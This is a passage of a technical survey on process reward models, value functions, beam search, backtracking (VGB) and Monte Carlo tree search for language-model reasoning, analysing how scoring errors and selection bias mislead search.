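Dalal and colleagues examined Mistral's answers in high-school biology to see how search went wrong. Perplexity-guided search at width 4 answered 59.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.0% for single samples. In the 25 questions they traced that the single sample got right and the search got wrong, the search's wrong solution consistently had a higher score than the right one. In one case, the wrong solution scored −2.84 and the right one −6.71.

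The 25 cases where the search turned a right answer into a wrong one are weaker evidence than they seem. The search picks the highest-scored of many candidates, so its solution would usually outscore a single sample whether it was right or wrong. It would be more informative to compare these scores with those from cases where the search turned a wrong answer into a right one, but Dalal and colleagues don't report them.

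Equal, independent noise can't by itself make the top-scored candidate worse on average than a random pick, so if the losses for Llama and Mistral are real, the errors must be related to the content of the solutions. Errors can be correlated even though the model samples each candidate separately and the scorer rates each one separately, which is Dalal and colleagues' argument for independence. Perplexity always gives the same text the same score, so its errors come from features of the text, and those features recur. Candidates that continue the same partial solution also share most of the text that the score covers.

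A small relationship between scoring error and correctness would be enough to make the top-scored step less likely to be right as the pool grows. Suppose that 60% of a model's next steps are right and that scores have a standard deviation of 1 among both right and wrong steps. If the two groups have the same average score, the top-scored step is right 60% of the time in a pool of any size, much like Qwen's flat results. If wrong steps score just 0.3 higher on average, the top-scored step is right 53% of the time in a pool of four and 47% in a pool of 16.

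Perplexity could plausibly have such a bias, because a step that restates the question or applies a familiar formula in the wrong place is highly predictable. A PRM may have a milder version of the same bias, since Tiwari and colleagues suspect that PRMs learn superficial signs of valid reasoning. Nobody has shown that this happened on MR-BEN. Comparing the perplexity of right and wrong steps written for the same question would test this directly.

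### Margins, pilot runs and a proposed correction

Dalal and colleagues suggest using the *score margin*, the difference between the two highest scores, as a warning sign that needs no answer key. In the biology test, 44.3% of 2,770 selections had a margin below 0.1, which they interpret as near-random selection. One choice between a wrong and a right answer had a margin of 0.009.

A small margin relative to the spread of scores is a reason to distrust a ranking, but a large margin is only weak evidence that the ranking is right, because a scorer that rates fluent mistakes far above correct candidates would also produce large margins. Margins shrink as the pool grows, even if the scorer stays the same. For normally distributed scores, the average margin is 1.13 standard deviations with two candidates, 0.73 with four and 0.48 with 16. Two candidates may also have similar scores because they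 mean nearly the same thing, in which case the choice between them hardly matters.

Their other suggestion is to compare widths 1 and 2 on a small set of questions with known answers. This tests what users care about and would also catch errors that depend on the content. But the set can't be very small. Llama gained roughly four points from width 1 to width 2 with the PRM, and at an accuracy of about 60%, a difference of four points reaches two standard errors only with about 1,200 questions at each width. Comparing the results question by question would reduce the number needed.

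They also propose, but haven't tested, correcting the bias by subtracting the estimated inflation from the highest score. Subtracting the same amount from every candidate would leave their order unchanged, so the search would keep the same steps. Subtracting it only from the top candidate could move the runner-up into first place, even though the runner-up's rank is also partly due to luck. The correction makes more sense for comparing the top candidate with something outside the pool, such as a fresh single sample, or for reporting how good the top candidate is. Even then, the spread of scores across candidates is a poor estimate of the noise because it includes real differences in quality.

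### Spreading the beam across different paths

If a scorer overrates a group of similar steps, keeping four of them gives the search four chances to make the same mistake. Joo and Klabjan (2026) try to prevent this in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. They split a PRM's error into a fixed, path-dependent bias and independent random noise, and assume that similar paths have similar biases.

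Their analysis of the noise gives a lower limit on the chance of choosing a dead end, a partial solution that can no longer lead to the right answer. The limit comes from the probability that every viable candidate scores below some cutoff while at least one dead end scores above it. With one viable candidate among 16 and the noisier scorer from the earlier table, the limit is 42% when the search keeps only the top candidate. The true chance is 68%, and it drops to 32% when the search keeps four.

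These risks compound over a long solution. If a search has at least a 5% chance of losing its last viable path at each step, its chance of still having one after 20 steps is at most 36%.

For the bias, Joo and Klabjan change how the search chooses its survivors. Among all sets of m candidates, their method, *maximin search*, looks for the one with the highest value of

total score − B·√(sum of similarities)

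The sum covers every ordered pair of candidates in the set, including each candidate paired with itself. Similarities run from 0 to 1 and come from the PRM's internal representation of each partial solution. The constant B sets the size of the shared error that the search should guard against. Four identical candidates have a penalty of 4B, while four unrelated ones have a penalty of 2B. Joo and Klabjan prove that if errors vary smoothly between similar paths, this penalty equals the largest total error the set could have.

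For example, suppose a search must keep two of three steps, which score 0.90, 0.88 and 0.80. The first two are nearly the same fluent step, with a similarity of 0.95, and the third has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. Ordinary beam search keeps the first two. With B = 0.3, the penalty reduces their total from 1.78 to 1.19, but reduces the total for the first and third from 1.70 to only 1.25, so maximin search keeps the first and third. Unlike subtracting one constant from every score, this penalty can change which steps the search keeps.

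Joo and Klabjan tested the method with a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, sampling four next steps for every partial solution in the beam. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH500 and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

| Model | Test | Width 4, ordinary | Width 4, maximin | Width 16, ordinary | Width 16, maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 87.4 | 88.9 | 87.5 | 89.3 |
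| | MATH500 | 72.4 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | GSM8K | 88.9 | 89.8 | 91.4 | 91.2 |
| | MATH500 | 63.2 | 63.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

Maximin search did better in seven of the eight comparisons, by 1.9 points on average across all eight, and added less than 1% to the running time. The researchers' headline improvement of 17–35% is relative to ordinary beam search and includes the small AIME exams, where one or two extra solutions can double a low score. It also doesn't match their results table, which gives average relative gains of 3–28%.

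Widening the ordinary beam from 4 to 16, which raises the pool from 16 candidates to 64, improved accuracy in all eight comparisons, including those on AIME. If accuracy with this PRM starts to fall at some width, that width must be above 16 on these tests.

In another test, Joo and Klabjan added independent noise to the PRM's scores on 100 MATH500 problems. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.0, which is very large for scores that usually lie between 0 and 1, cut the ordinary beam's accuracy by 12.7% of its original level. Tripling the noise raised the loss only to 16.9%. The loss would be expected to level off like this if the choices were already close to random. Maximin search lost 1.4% and 5.4% at the same two noise levels. The penalty it applies to a path grows when the path's step scores vary widely, so added noise makes the search rely less on the scores and more on variety.

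### An early lead that disappears

To justify using a scorer, beam search must also outperform *repeated sampling*, in which the model writes many complete solutions independently. *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared the two by *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one solution is correct. Coverage doesn't depend on picking the right solution at the end, so it shows whether the search has discarded every correct path.

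| Method on GSM8K | Coverage with 1 solution | Coverage with 16 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 52.9% | 90.8% |
| Search with an ordinary value model | 75.4% | 85.8% |
| Search with an uncertainty-aware value model | 67.8% | 90.5% |

With one solution, ordinary value-guided search beats repeated sampling by 22.5 percentage points, a relative gain of 43%. With 16, it trails by five points. Yu and colleagues attribute this to value models becoming unreliable on reasoning paths unlike those in their training data. Repeated sampling has no scorer to discard an unusual but correct path, so it keeps finding solutions that the search misses. Unlike in the decline that Dalal and colleagues describe, the search here still improves with more solutions, but more slowly than repeated sampling.

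To address this, Yu and colleagues use a value model that estimates its own uncertainty as well as the value. The search then uses a form of *Thompson sampling*: it draws a plausible value for each candidate, based on the model's uncertainty, and keeps the candidates with the highest drawn values. A candidate with a low but uncertain estimate therefore sometimes survives. This method reduced the early lead by about a third. At 16 solutions, it recovered almost all of the lost coverage but still did no better than repeated sampling. It was also ineffective on MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

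Yu and colleagues also tried ranking candidates by an upper confidence bound, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate. This did worse than ordinary value-guided search, probably because choosing the highest score already favours noisy estimates, and the bonus favours them more.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) found that beam search and other PRM-guided searches did no better than scoring complete solutions and keeping the best, despite using more computation. It also reports that PRM scores became less reliable deeper into a solution. Joo and Klabjan's proofs assume the opposite, that errors shrink as the answer gets closer, so late steps may be riskier than their analysis implies.

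*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimates a PRM's uncertainty by scoring the same text several times with random parts of the network switched off. A separate controller, trained by reinforcement learning, uses these estimates to allocate extra computation. The paper reports that this reduces the harm done when the PRM scores unfamiliar reasoning.

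*Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* describes a similar idea that failed. Its method trains a second model to predict when the PRM will be wrong, and samples more next steps where that model predicts an error. The predictions were good on held-out data resembling the training set. In search, however, the method only matched ordinary beam search on instruction-tuned models. On models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, it lowered accuracy, and the loss grew with more computation. The researchers attribute this to search producing text unlike the training data of both the PRM and the second model, which makes the uncertainty estimates unreliable in the same places as the scores.

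## Value functions learned from rollouts, and backtracking

Many of the PRMs and value models that guide these searches learn to predict the results of rollouts that developers run before any search. Errors in the rollouts become errors in the training data, and the trained model adds errors of its own.

### Turning rollouts into labels

*Math-Shepherd* (2023), the source of the PRM in Dalal and colleagues' beam search experiment, was an early method of this kind. It starts with model-written solutions to problems with known answers. From the end of each step, a language model called the *completer* finishes the solution several times. A program checks the final answers, and the results become the step's label, so no human has to judge the step. Reinforcement learning with this PRM raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%, and using the PRM to choose among several answers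 raised it to 89.1%.

A *soft label* is the share of completions that reach the right answer. A *hard label* is 1 if any completion does and 0 otherwise, so it is the maximum of the completions' rewards, as in the formula in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026). Hard labels therefore overestimate a step's value on average, for the same reason that a search overestimates the value of its winner. With eight completions, a step with a value of 0.2 has an average hard label of 0.83.

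Labelling takes a lot of computation. At eight completions per step, a ten-step solution needs 80. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a method called OmegaPRM, which reduces this work by looking only for the first wrong step, using binary search. A 16-step solution then takes about four checks instead of 16, although one misleading check can send the search to the wrong half.

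Rohatgi and colleagues use a simpler scheme in which the language model writes a whole text, and every partial text along the way gets the final reward as its label. Each label comes from a single completion, so it is very noisy, but fitting a value model by least squares averages the noise over similar texts. With unlimited data and a flexible enough value model, the fit would give the exact value.

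### What eight completions can show

Both kinds of label measure the completer's success from a step rather than the step's correctness. Suppose the completer reaches the right answer 5% of the time from a sound first step in a difficult problem. All eight completions then fail with probability 66%, and the step gets a hard label of 0. Suppose another step contains an arithmetic slip, but the completer still reaches the right answer from it 20% of the time, perhaps by noticing the slip or by making a second error that cancels it. This step gets a hard label of 1 with probability 83%. Using 64 completions raises the sound step's chance of a correct label to 96%, but it also makes the faulty step almost certain to pass.

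Soft labels don't solve this, because a sound step in a hard problem still gets a lower label than a faulty step in an easy one. They can also hide how many completions the estimate is based on. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) trains a PRM on soft labels and treats values near 0.5 as uncertain, but four successes in eight completions and 400 in 800 both give a label of 0.5.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes what the Qwen team at Alibaba learned from labelling solutions with rollouts. The team checked by hand solutions that had right answers and found that a substantial share contained faulty steps, with a larger share on harder problems. They argue that rollout labels in effect turn a PRM into a value model, which predicts success instead of checking the current step.

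For a search that only needs the right final answer, future success is arguably a better target than step correctness, so a wrong step from which the model usually recovers deserves a fairly high value. If users need sound reasoning, as in a proof, the same score makes the step an exploitative continuation. The choice of target also affects how a search should combine scores. Zhang and colleagues found that for PRMs trained on rollout labels, the last step's score ranked solutions better than the product or minimum of all the step scores. Each score already predicts the final outcome, so multiplying them counts the same chance of success more than once.

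### Rollout labels compared with other labels

Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources and tested the resulting PRMs in two ways. On ProcessBench, the PRM must find the first wrong step in a solution or judge that every step is correct. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on error-free ones. In the other test, the PRM picked one of eight answers to each question in seven benchmarks.

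| Source of labels | Solutions | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH | F1, average of four sets | Accuracy, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| 72B model as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The comparison between the new rollouts and the judge is the cleanest because both labelled the same solutions. The PRM trained on rollout labels did better on GSM8K's easy word problems and much worse on Omni-MATH's olympiad problems. On Omni-MATH, it located 12% of the first errors and accepted only 54% of the sound solutions, as one would expect if many sound steps had been labelled 0. But the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data accepted 95% of the sound solutions and located 4% of the first errors,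 so rollout labels don't always make a PRM reject too many sound solutions.

When the PRMs pick among eight answers, the ranking almost reverses, and the PRM trained on the new rollout labels comes first. The gaps are small, however, and a majority vote over the same eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than any of these PRMs. Zhang and colleagues think the rollout-trained PRM does well here partly because it tolerates bad reasoning that ends in a right answer. On 521 ProcessBench solutions of this kind, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the faulty step 3.8% of the time and the PRM trained on human labels found it 38.2% of the time, averaged over the four problem sets.

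Their remedy is to keep a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agree on where the first error is. About 40% of the solutions passed this filter, and training on them gave roughly the same ProcessBench score as training on all the judge's labels. Hard labels were much better than soft ones after filtering, though the two had been about equal before. This makes sense if the main problem with hard labels is that steps which succeeded by luck are marked correct, because the judge removes many of those. The team's released 7-billion-parameter PRM was trained on filtered data and has an average F1 of 73.5. It picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, 1.4 points above the majority vote. Part of the gain probably comes from the judge, which is ten times larger than the PRM.

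### How a small error grows with length

Even small errors in a scorer can badly mislead a search over a long text. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, a model writes a text of H letters, each equally likely to be a, b or c, and the text earns a reward of 1 if it contains no c. A partial text without a c therefore has a value of 2/3 raised to the number of letters still to come. The scorer's estimate equals this value, except that it is 10% too high when the latest letter is a.

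Token-by-token sampling picks each letter with probability proportional to the model's probability times the estimate. It never picks c. It should pick a and b equally often, but it picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%. In a text of 100 letters, this adds 2.4 a's on average, which is less than the normal variation of about five. In a text of 10,000 letters, it adds 238, while the normal variation is only 50. The surplus grows in proportion to the length H and the variation grows with its square root, so the distance from the target grows roughly as ε√H, where ε is the size of the error, until it nears its maximum. The table gives this distance for ε = 0.1, measured as the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

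| Length (letters) | Distance from target |
|---|---|
| 25 | 9% |
| 100 | 19% |
| 400 | 37% |
| 1,600 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

No estimate is more than 10% too high, but the sampler applies the 10% again each time it writes an a. A particular text with 60 a's is therefore 6.7 times as likely as one with 40, when the two should be equally likely. Selection bias doesn't contribute, because the sampler never takes a maximum.

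The errors would not build up if each estimate equalled the average of the estimates one letter later. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this holds even when the estimates are wrong, because such estimates are the exact values for some other reward. In the three-letter example, the average after a text ending in b is 5% higher than the estimate for that text. Fitting a model to rollouts doesn't enforce this equality.

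In their other example, the value estimates are delayed rather than too high. The model writes 0s and 1s with equal probability, but under the target distribution 1s should make up 73% of the text. The estimate for each partial text is the exact value of that text without its latest digit. Both possible next digits therefore get the same score, and the sampler writes 1 only half the time. The delayed estimates don't help choose the next digit, but they do show whether the previous one was good. A sampler could use this information if it could delete what it had written.

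### A random walk that can step back

Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), adds this ability. It treats all the partial texts as a tree and moves through them at random. In each round, it stays where it is with probability one half. Otherwise, it either deletes the latest token or adds a new one. Write s for the current text, V̂ for the estimated value and p(a | s) for the model's probability of the next token a. The weights of the moves are

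delete the latest token: V̂(s)

add token a: p(a | s) · V̂(s followed by a)

The algorithm divides the weights by their total to get probabilities. In the delay example, when VGB moves from an unfinished text, it deletes a 0 with probability 65% and a 1 with probability 41%, so it gradually replaces 0s with 1s.

In the long run, the time that the walk spends at each text is proportional to the total weight of the text's links. Each link joins a text s to the text u that is one token shorter, and its weight is the weight of a move along it multiplied by the model's probability of the text where the move starts. The proportionality holds because this product is the same in both directions. Adding the token a to u gives p(u) · p(a | u) · V̂(s), which equals p(s) · V̂(s), and deleting it from s also gives p(s) · V̂(s).

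An unfinished text is linked to its shorter version and to its possible continuations, so errors in any of those estimates affect how often the walk visits it. A complete text has only one link, with weight p(s) · V̂(s). If V̂ equals the true reward for complete texts, this weight equals the target weight, which is the model's probability times the reward. Errors in the estimates for unfinished texts can then slow the walk, but they can't change the relative frequencies of complete texts.

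This is why VGB needs an exact final reward. If the final score is also an estimate, its error stays in the output, although it enters only once instead of at every token. In the three-letter example, 52.4% of the complete texts would end in a, and the distance from the target would be 2.4% at any length. A program can compute the exact reward for nested brackets or forbidden letters. For a mathematics problem with no answer key, the final score might have to come from a PRM, whose scores contain errors.

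The idea comes from a 1989 algorithm by Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum, which uses rough counts of a problem's solutions to sample those solutions accurately.

### What the walk costs

If the estimates are exact, the weights for adding a token sum to the weight for deleting one, because a value is the average of the values one step later. The walk is therefore as likely to delete a token as to add one. Its typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of moves, so reaching a length of H takes about H² moves.

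Rohatgi and colleagues prove that roughly H²(1 + ε)⁴ moves are enough, up to logarithmic factors, if every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. A scorer that may be off by a factor of two raises this bound 16-fold but doesn't change the distribution that the walk converges to. However, the walk may stop at an unfinished text. Its guaranteed chance of stopping at a complete one is only about 1/H, so the basic algorithm may need around H restarts and H³ moves in total. Making the walk stay longer at complete texts reduces the total to about H². Even then, a 1,000-token text takes on the order of a million sequential moves, compared with 1,000 for ordinary decoding.

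Generating complete texts and discarding the failures also gives the exact distribution, but it can take exponentially long. In the three-letter example, only about one in 430,000 32-letter texts contains no c.

A trained scorer is unlikely to be within a fixed factor of the truth on every possible text. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker result that requires only that the average error over texts from the target distribution be limited, and doesn't require an exact final reward. VGB then covers most of the target, meaning that its probability for a typical target text is too small by at most a bounded factor. With 32 tokens, an error of 10% and a failure rate of 10%, that factor is about 18,600. It grows only in proportion to length, which matters in theory, but the guarantee is weak for texts this short.

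### Tests on letters, brackets and Python

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped the walk at the first complete text it reached instead of running it for a fixed number of moves. This saves time, but they acknowledge that it can bias the output. Their guarantees therefore don't cover the version they tested.

For the three-letter problem, small neural networks were trained on 500 to 10,000 rollouts and used to generate texts of 5 to 10 letters. VGB and token-by-token sampling both used the exact final reward, but VGB's output was closer to the target, especially for longer texts. Another task tested the effect of delayed information, using strings of 32 to 50 binary digits divided into blocks. The last digit of each block revealed whether the earlier ones were acceptable. The networks soon learned to read this digit but took much longer to learn to predict it. During that period,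 token-by-token sampling amounted to guessing at every block, which succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts with ten blocks. VGB could backtrack after a bad result, and it found valid strings in less wall-clock time.

In the bracket task, a small Transformer trained from scratch had to complete a string of correctly nested round and square brackets. The half it was given contained only round brackets, which were rare in training. The table shows the results of 3,000 attempts per method, with a trained value function and no exact final reward.

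| Method | Steps per text | Correct | Distinct correct texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Token-by-token sampling | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Top-scored of eight next tokens | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Always taking the highest-scoring of eight tokens was the most accurate method, but it produced the same few texts repeatedly. VGB was nearly as accurate and far more varied. The version of VGB with momentum, which reverses direction less often, needed a fifth as many steps.

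If a program can check the finished string, repeating token-by-token sampling until a string passes would take about 29 steps per correct text, far fewer than VGB. VGB's remaining advantage would be a more accurate distribution. On 12 such prefixes, this time with the exact final reward, the average error in where opening brackets appeared was 0.25 for VGB and 0.39 for token-by-token sampling, and VGB did better on every prefix. VGB with momentum did no better than token-by-token sampling on this measure.

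Sampling whole strings from the model and discarding the failures would have given the exact distribution in an average of 604 steps, compared with 416 for VGB. Training the value function for a single prefix also took 10,000 completions. At the 2.8% success rate in the table, about 280 of those would already be correct strings from the target distribution. VGB therefore has little practical advantage for strings this short. The argument for VGB depends on longer texts, where discarding failures becomes impractical.

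In the Python task, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, had to write a valid test in 32 tokens for a function that adds an item to a list. Both methods again used the exact final reward, so they were compared on how closely their tests matched the target distribution.

| Measure | VGB | Token-by-token sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Error in distribution of list lengths | 69.8 ± 8.0 | 92.2 ± 6.6 |
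| Error in share of lists containing strings | 0.017 ± 0.002 | 0.014 ± 0.003 |
| Share of distinct lists | 0.374 ± 0.003 | 0.370 ± 0.004 |

Only the difference in list lengths is larger than chance would easily explain, at about 2.2 standard errors if the two results are independent. The paper gives the number of repetitions as 20 in one place and 10 in another. In a related test of accuracy, VGB did better when the value function used the model's internal states averaged over the whole text, but this advantage disappeared when the value function used only the latest state.

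Backtracking can help without any trained value function. The same model had to write a 32-token sentence without the letter e, which it managed in 6 of 10,000 ordinary attempts. The usual method blocks forbidden tokens one at a time, which can leave no natural way to continue. In one example, it led to the spelling "hamburgars". VGB's sentences were more probable under a larger model than those from the usual method, and GPT-4o-mini judged them coherent more often.

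### Other forms of backtracking

A search that needs only one good answer can use simpler rules. *Improving Test-Time Search for LLMs with Backtracking Against In-Context Value Verifiers* uses a PRM to locate the problematic step in a solution, so the search can return to that step instead of starting over.

Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026) show in *Caterpillar of Thoughts* how much work backtracking can save. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and each attempt at a step has an even chance of ending in a dead end that the search can recognise. Retrying each failed step takes 40 attempts on average, while starting over after each failure takes about a million tries. They prove that, with exact knowledge of the expected number of steps to the goal, the best strategy only has to compare the latest text with the best text so far. Averaging repeated estimates keeps the method efficient if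 their noise is independent. If the errors are fixed and an adversary chooses them, even small relative errors can defeat every efficient search.

On the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, a version of their method solved 81% of problems using an average of 15,300 tokens. Tree of Thoughts, an earlier search method, solved 74% using 19,200. The 81% is the better of two runs, so it may be slightly inflated.

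VGB can delete only the latest token, so correcting an early mistake means deleting everything after it. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) extends the walk to models that fill in blanks in any order. The walk can then erase a block anywhere in the text, and it favours blocks whose removal leaves a higher-value text.

*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares VGB with particle filtering. It proves that a particle filter can also prevent small scoring errors from building up, using a number of particles that grows with the square of the text's length. The particles can run in parallel, so the running time grows only linearly with length, whereas VGB must make its moves in sequence. But even with a perfect scorer, an ordinary particle filter needs at least on the order of √H particles for a text of length H, while token-by-token sampling needs to generate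 only one text.

Matching the target distribution more closely may not produce more right answers. Golowich and colleagues ran a particle filter on ten MATH500 problems and varied how sharply the PRM's scores separated good partial solutions from bad ones. Settings that moved the scores further from the target often gave higher accuracy. They suspect that sharper scores remove more wrong solutions but also some right ones. Rohatgi and colleagues didn't test VGB on mathematical reasoning, so it isn't known whether its better distributions would help there.

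### Accuracy in the wrong place

VGB's guarantees require accurate estimates on texts from the target distribution, but training usually measures accuracy on texts from the model. Rohatgi and colleagues show with a counterexample that accuracy on the model's texts may not be enough. The model writes 32 random binary digits, and only texts that begin with sixteen 0s earn any reward. One of these texts earns so much more than the others that it has half of the target's total probability. The estimates are exact for the first half of the text, but in the second half they leave out this special text's extra reward. Averaged over the model's texts, the relative error is less than 0.002%, because the model almost never begins with sixteen 0s. But the estimates contain no information about which of the 65,536 endings is the special one, so without an exact final reward no algorithm can do better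 than guessing.

Real scorers are unlikely to fail in such a clear-cut way, but rollout training has the same weakness. The model produces few excellent texts for hard problems, so the value function learns little about the texts that a successful search reaches. Labelling partial texts from the search would provide more relevant data, but each new round of labels would require more completions.

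## Monte Carlo tree search for reasoning and agent planning

VGB moves through the tree at random, one token at a time. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) instead uses the results of earlier attempts to decide which partial text to develop next. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) reduce tree search to two operations: stopping an attempt that is going badly, and resetting to any earlier state that seems likely to succeed. They argue that these operations make search more efficient than sampling whole solutions in parallel but don't fundamentally change what the model can solve. In the experiment they cite, search was nearly four times as efficient on the Game of 24. Both operations rely on estimated values, so errors in the estimates affect which states the search abandons.

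### Four phases and a selection rule

Each simulation selects a node, expands it, estimates its value and backs up the result. To select a node, the search starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest score until it reaches a node it has not yet expanded.

The usual selection rule is called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees). It gives each child the score

Q + c·√(ln N / n)

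where Q is the child's average result, n is its number of visits, N is its parent's number of visits, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for options with few visits.

Suppose a mathematics problem has three possible first steps, A, B and C, from which the model reaches the right answer 70%, 50% and 30% of the time. With c = 0.5, the search tries each step once, and only B succeeds. Suppose B's rollouts then alternate between failure and success.

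| Simulations so far | Visits to A, B, C | Average for B | Score of A and of C | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 1 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 1, 3, 1 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 1.03 |
| 6 | 1, 4, 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1, 8, 1 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 12 | 1, 10, 1 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Because B starts with a lucky result, the search simulates it nine more times in a row. If the search stopped after ten simulations, it would choose B by either average or visit count, although A is better. This is not unusual, since A's first rollout fails 30% of the time.

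The bonus for A grows without limit as N increases, so a long enough search always goes back to it. How long that takes depends heavily on c. With the same sequence of results, the waiting times are:

| Exploration constant c | Simulations before the search leaves B |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 48 |
| 0.2 | about 820 |
| 0.1 | about 72 billion |

UCT is guaranteed to find the best option eventually, but with a budget of 5 to 20 simulations this guarantee is of little use unless the exploration constant c is large. A large c spreads the simulations almost evenly, which gives up much of the advantage of search.

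*ReST-RL* uses c = 0.1 for code generation, with 20 rounds that each sample five continuations. Its bonus formula differs slightly, but a child visited once never gets a bonus above about 0.24. If the value model underrates a good line of code by more than that relative to its best rival, the search won't return to it. This small constant is less risky with a value model than with single pass/fail rollouts, because the model's estimates usually vary less.

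Some searches also multiply the bonus by the probability that a policy gives to each step. *Doubly Robust Monte Carlo Tree Search*, by Liu and Beam, uses the bonus c·p·√N/(1 + n), where p is that probability. Under this rule, the search seldom returns to a correct but unusual step that fails on its first visit. With c = 1, for example, such a step with a probability of 0.1 needs at least 100 simulations to overtake a rival averaging 0.5.

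The search keeps visiting a step whose early rollouts were lucky, so further results pull its average down towards the true value, but it rarely revisits an unlucky step, whose average stays too low. Suppose a step succeeds half the time and gets a second rollout only if its first one succeeds. Its estimate then averages 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.375, below the true value of 0.5. A search that samples again only after a failure has the opposite, upward bias. In a short tree search, losing a good step may well be a bigger problem than overrating a bad one.

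### Mean and maximum backups

UCT estimates a node's value by averaging every simulation that passed through it, including those that tried bad moves below it. Suppose a node has two children, worth 0.9 and 0.1, and the search has sent seven of its ten visits to the better one. The mean backup gives the node 0.66. If the search can choose the better child when it reaches the node, the node is worth 0.9, which a maximum backup would record.

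A maximum backup has the opposite problem when the estimates are noisy, because of selection bias. Taking the maximum at every level gives the maximum over all the leaves, so the bias grows with depth. The table shows two invented binary trees. In the first, every leaf is worth 0.5 and its estimate has independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.1. In the second, one leaf is worth 1, the rest are worth 0, the estimates are exact, and the search visits every leaf equally often.

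| Depth | Leaves | Maximum backup, equal leaves (true value 0.50) | Mean backup, one good leaf (true value 1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.68 | 0.06 |

The mean backup's error shrinks as the search concentrates its visits on good moves, but the maximum backup's error shrinks only as the leaf estimates improve. More visits may not improve those estimates if they come from a value model with a fixed error.

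Wei and colleagues list averages or sums as the typical backups in mathematics, where searches often depend on learned scorers. They list maximums for code generation, where unit tests give reliable results, and a maximum over averages for agents. These choices fit the pattern in the table.

Liu and Beam tested MaxMCTS, which takes the maximum of the simulated returns and the estimated values. On 500 GSM8K problems, it solved 75.0%, compared with 83.8% for ordinary MCTS. It also did far worse than ordinary MCTS at Go on a 5×5 board, where most of the reward comes at the end of the game, but far better on Atari games, where rewards generally come more often. Frequent rewards can expose an overestimate early, but in text generation the only reliable reward usually comes at the end. The game results are hard to interpret in detail because Liu and Beam's own method won every direct Go match against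 ordinary MCTS, while the ratings in the same paper imply a win rate of only 64%.

### Choosing with one sample and valuing with another

Van Hasselt's double estimator lets a search back up the maximum without its upward bias. In a tree, the search would use the first half of each child's rollouts to choose the best child, and the second half of that child's rollouts to estimate the value it passes to the parent.

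The table compares this with an ordinary maximum when each child gets eight rollouts.

| Children's true success rates | True value of best child | Ordinary maximum | Double estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight children at 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Two children at 60% and 40% | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

The double estimator is unbiased when the children are equal. When one child is better, it underestimates the value on average because the first half of the rollouts sometimes picks the wrong child. In the second example, its error is twice that of the ordinary maximum. Using only four rollouts to choose also lowers the chance of picking the better child from 79% to 71%. A search could avoid that loss by choosing with all eight rollouts and using the split only to estimate the value it passes to the parent.

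Using one half of the rollouts to choose a child and the other half to estimate its value is harder in MCTS than in a fixed comparison. Results from both halves influence which child gets the next rollout, so the halves are no longer independent. Running new rollouts after the choice would solve this at one node, but MCTS makes such choices at every node.

In a related step, Liu and Beam's method splits the returns from each action into two groups, averages each group, and then averages the two results. They describe this as cross-validation to reduce overfitting. But with groups of equal size, the formula as written gives the ordinary average of all the returns. To separate choosing an action from estimating its value, the method would have to use one group to choose and the other to estimate.

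### Rollouts that follow the wrong policy

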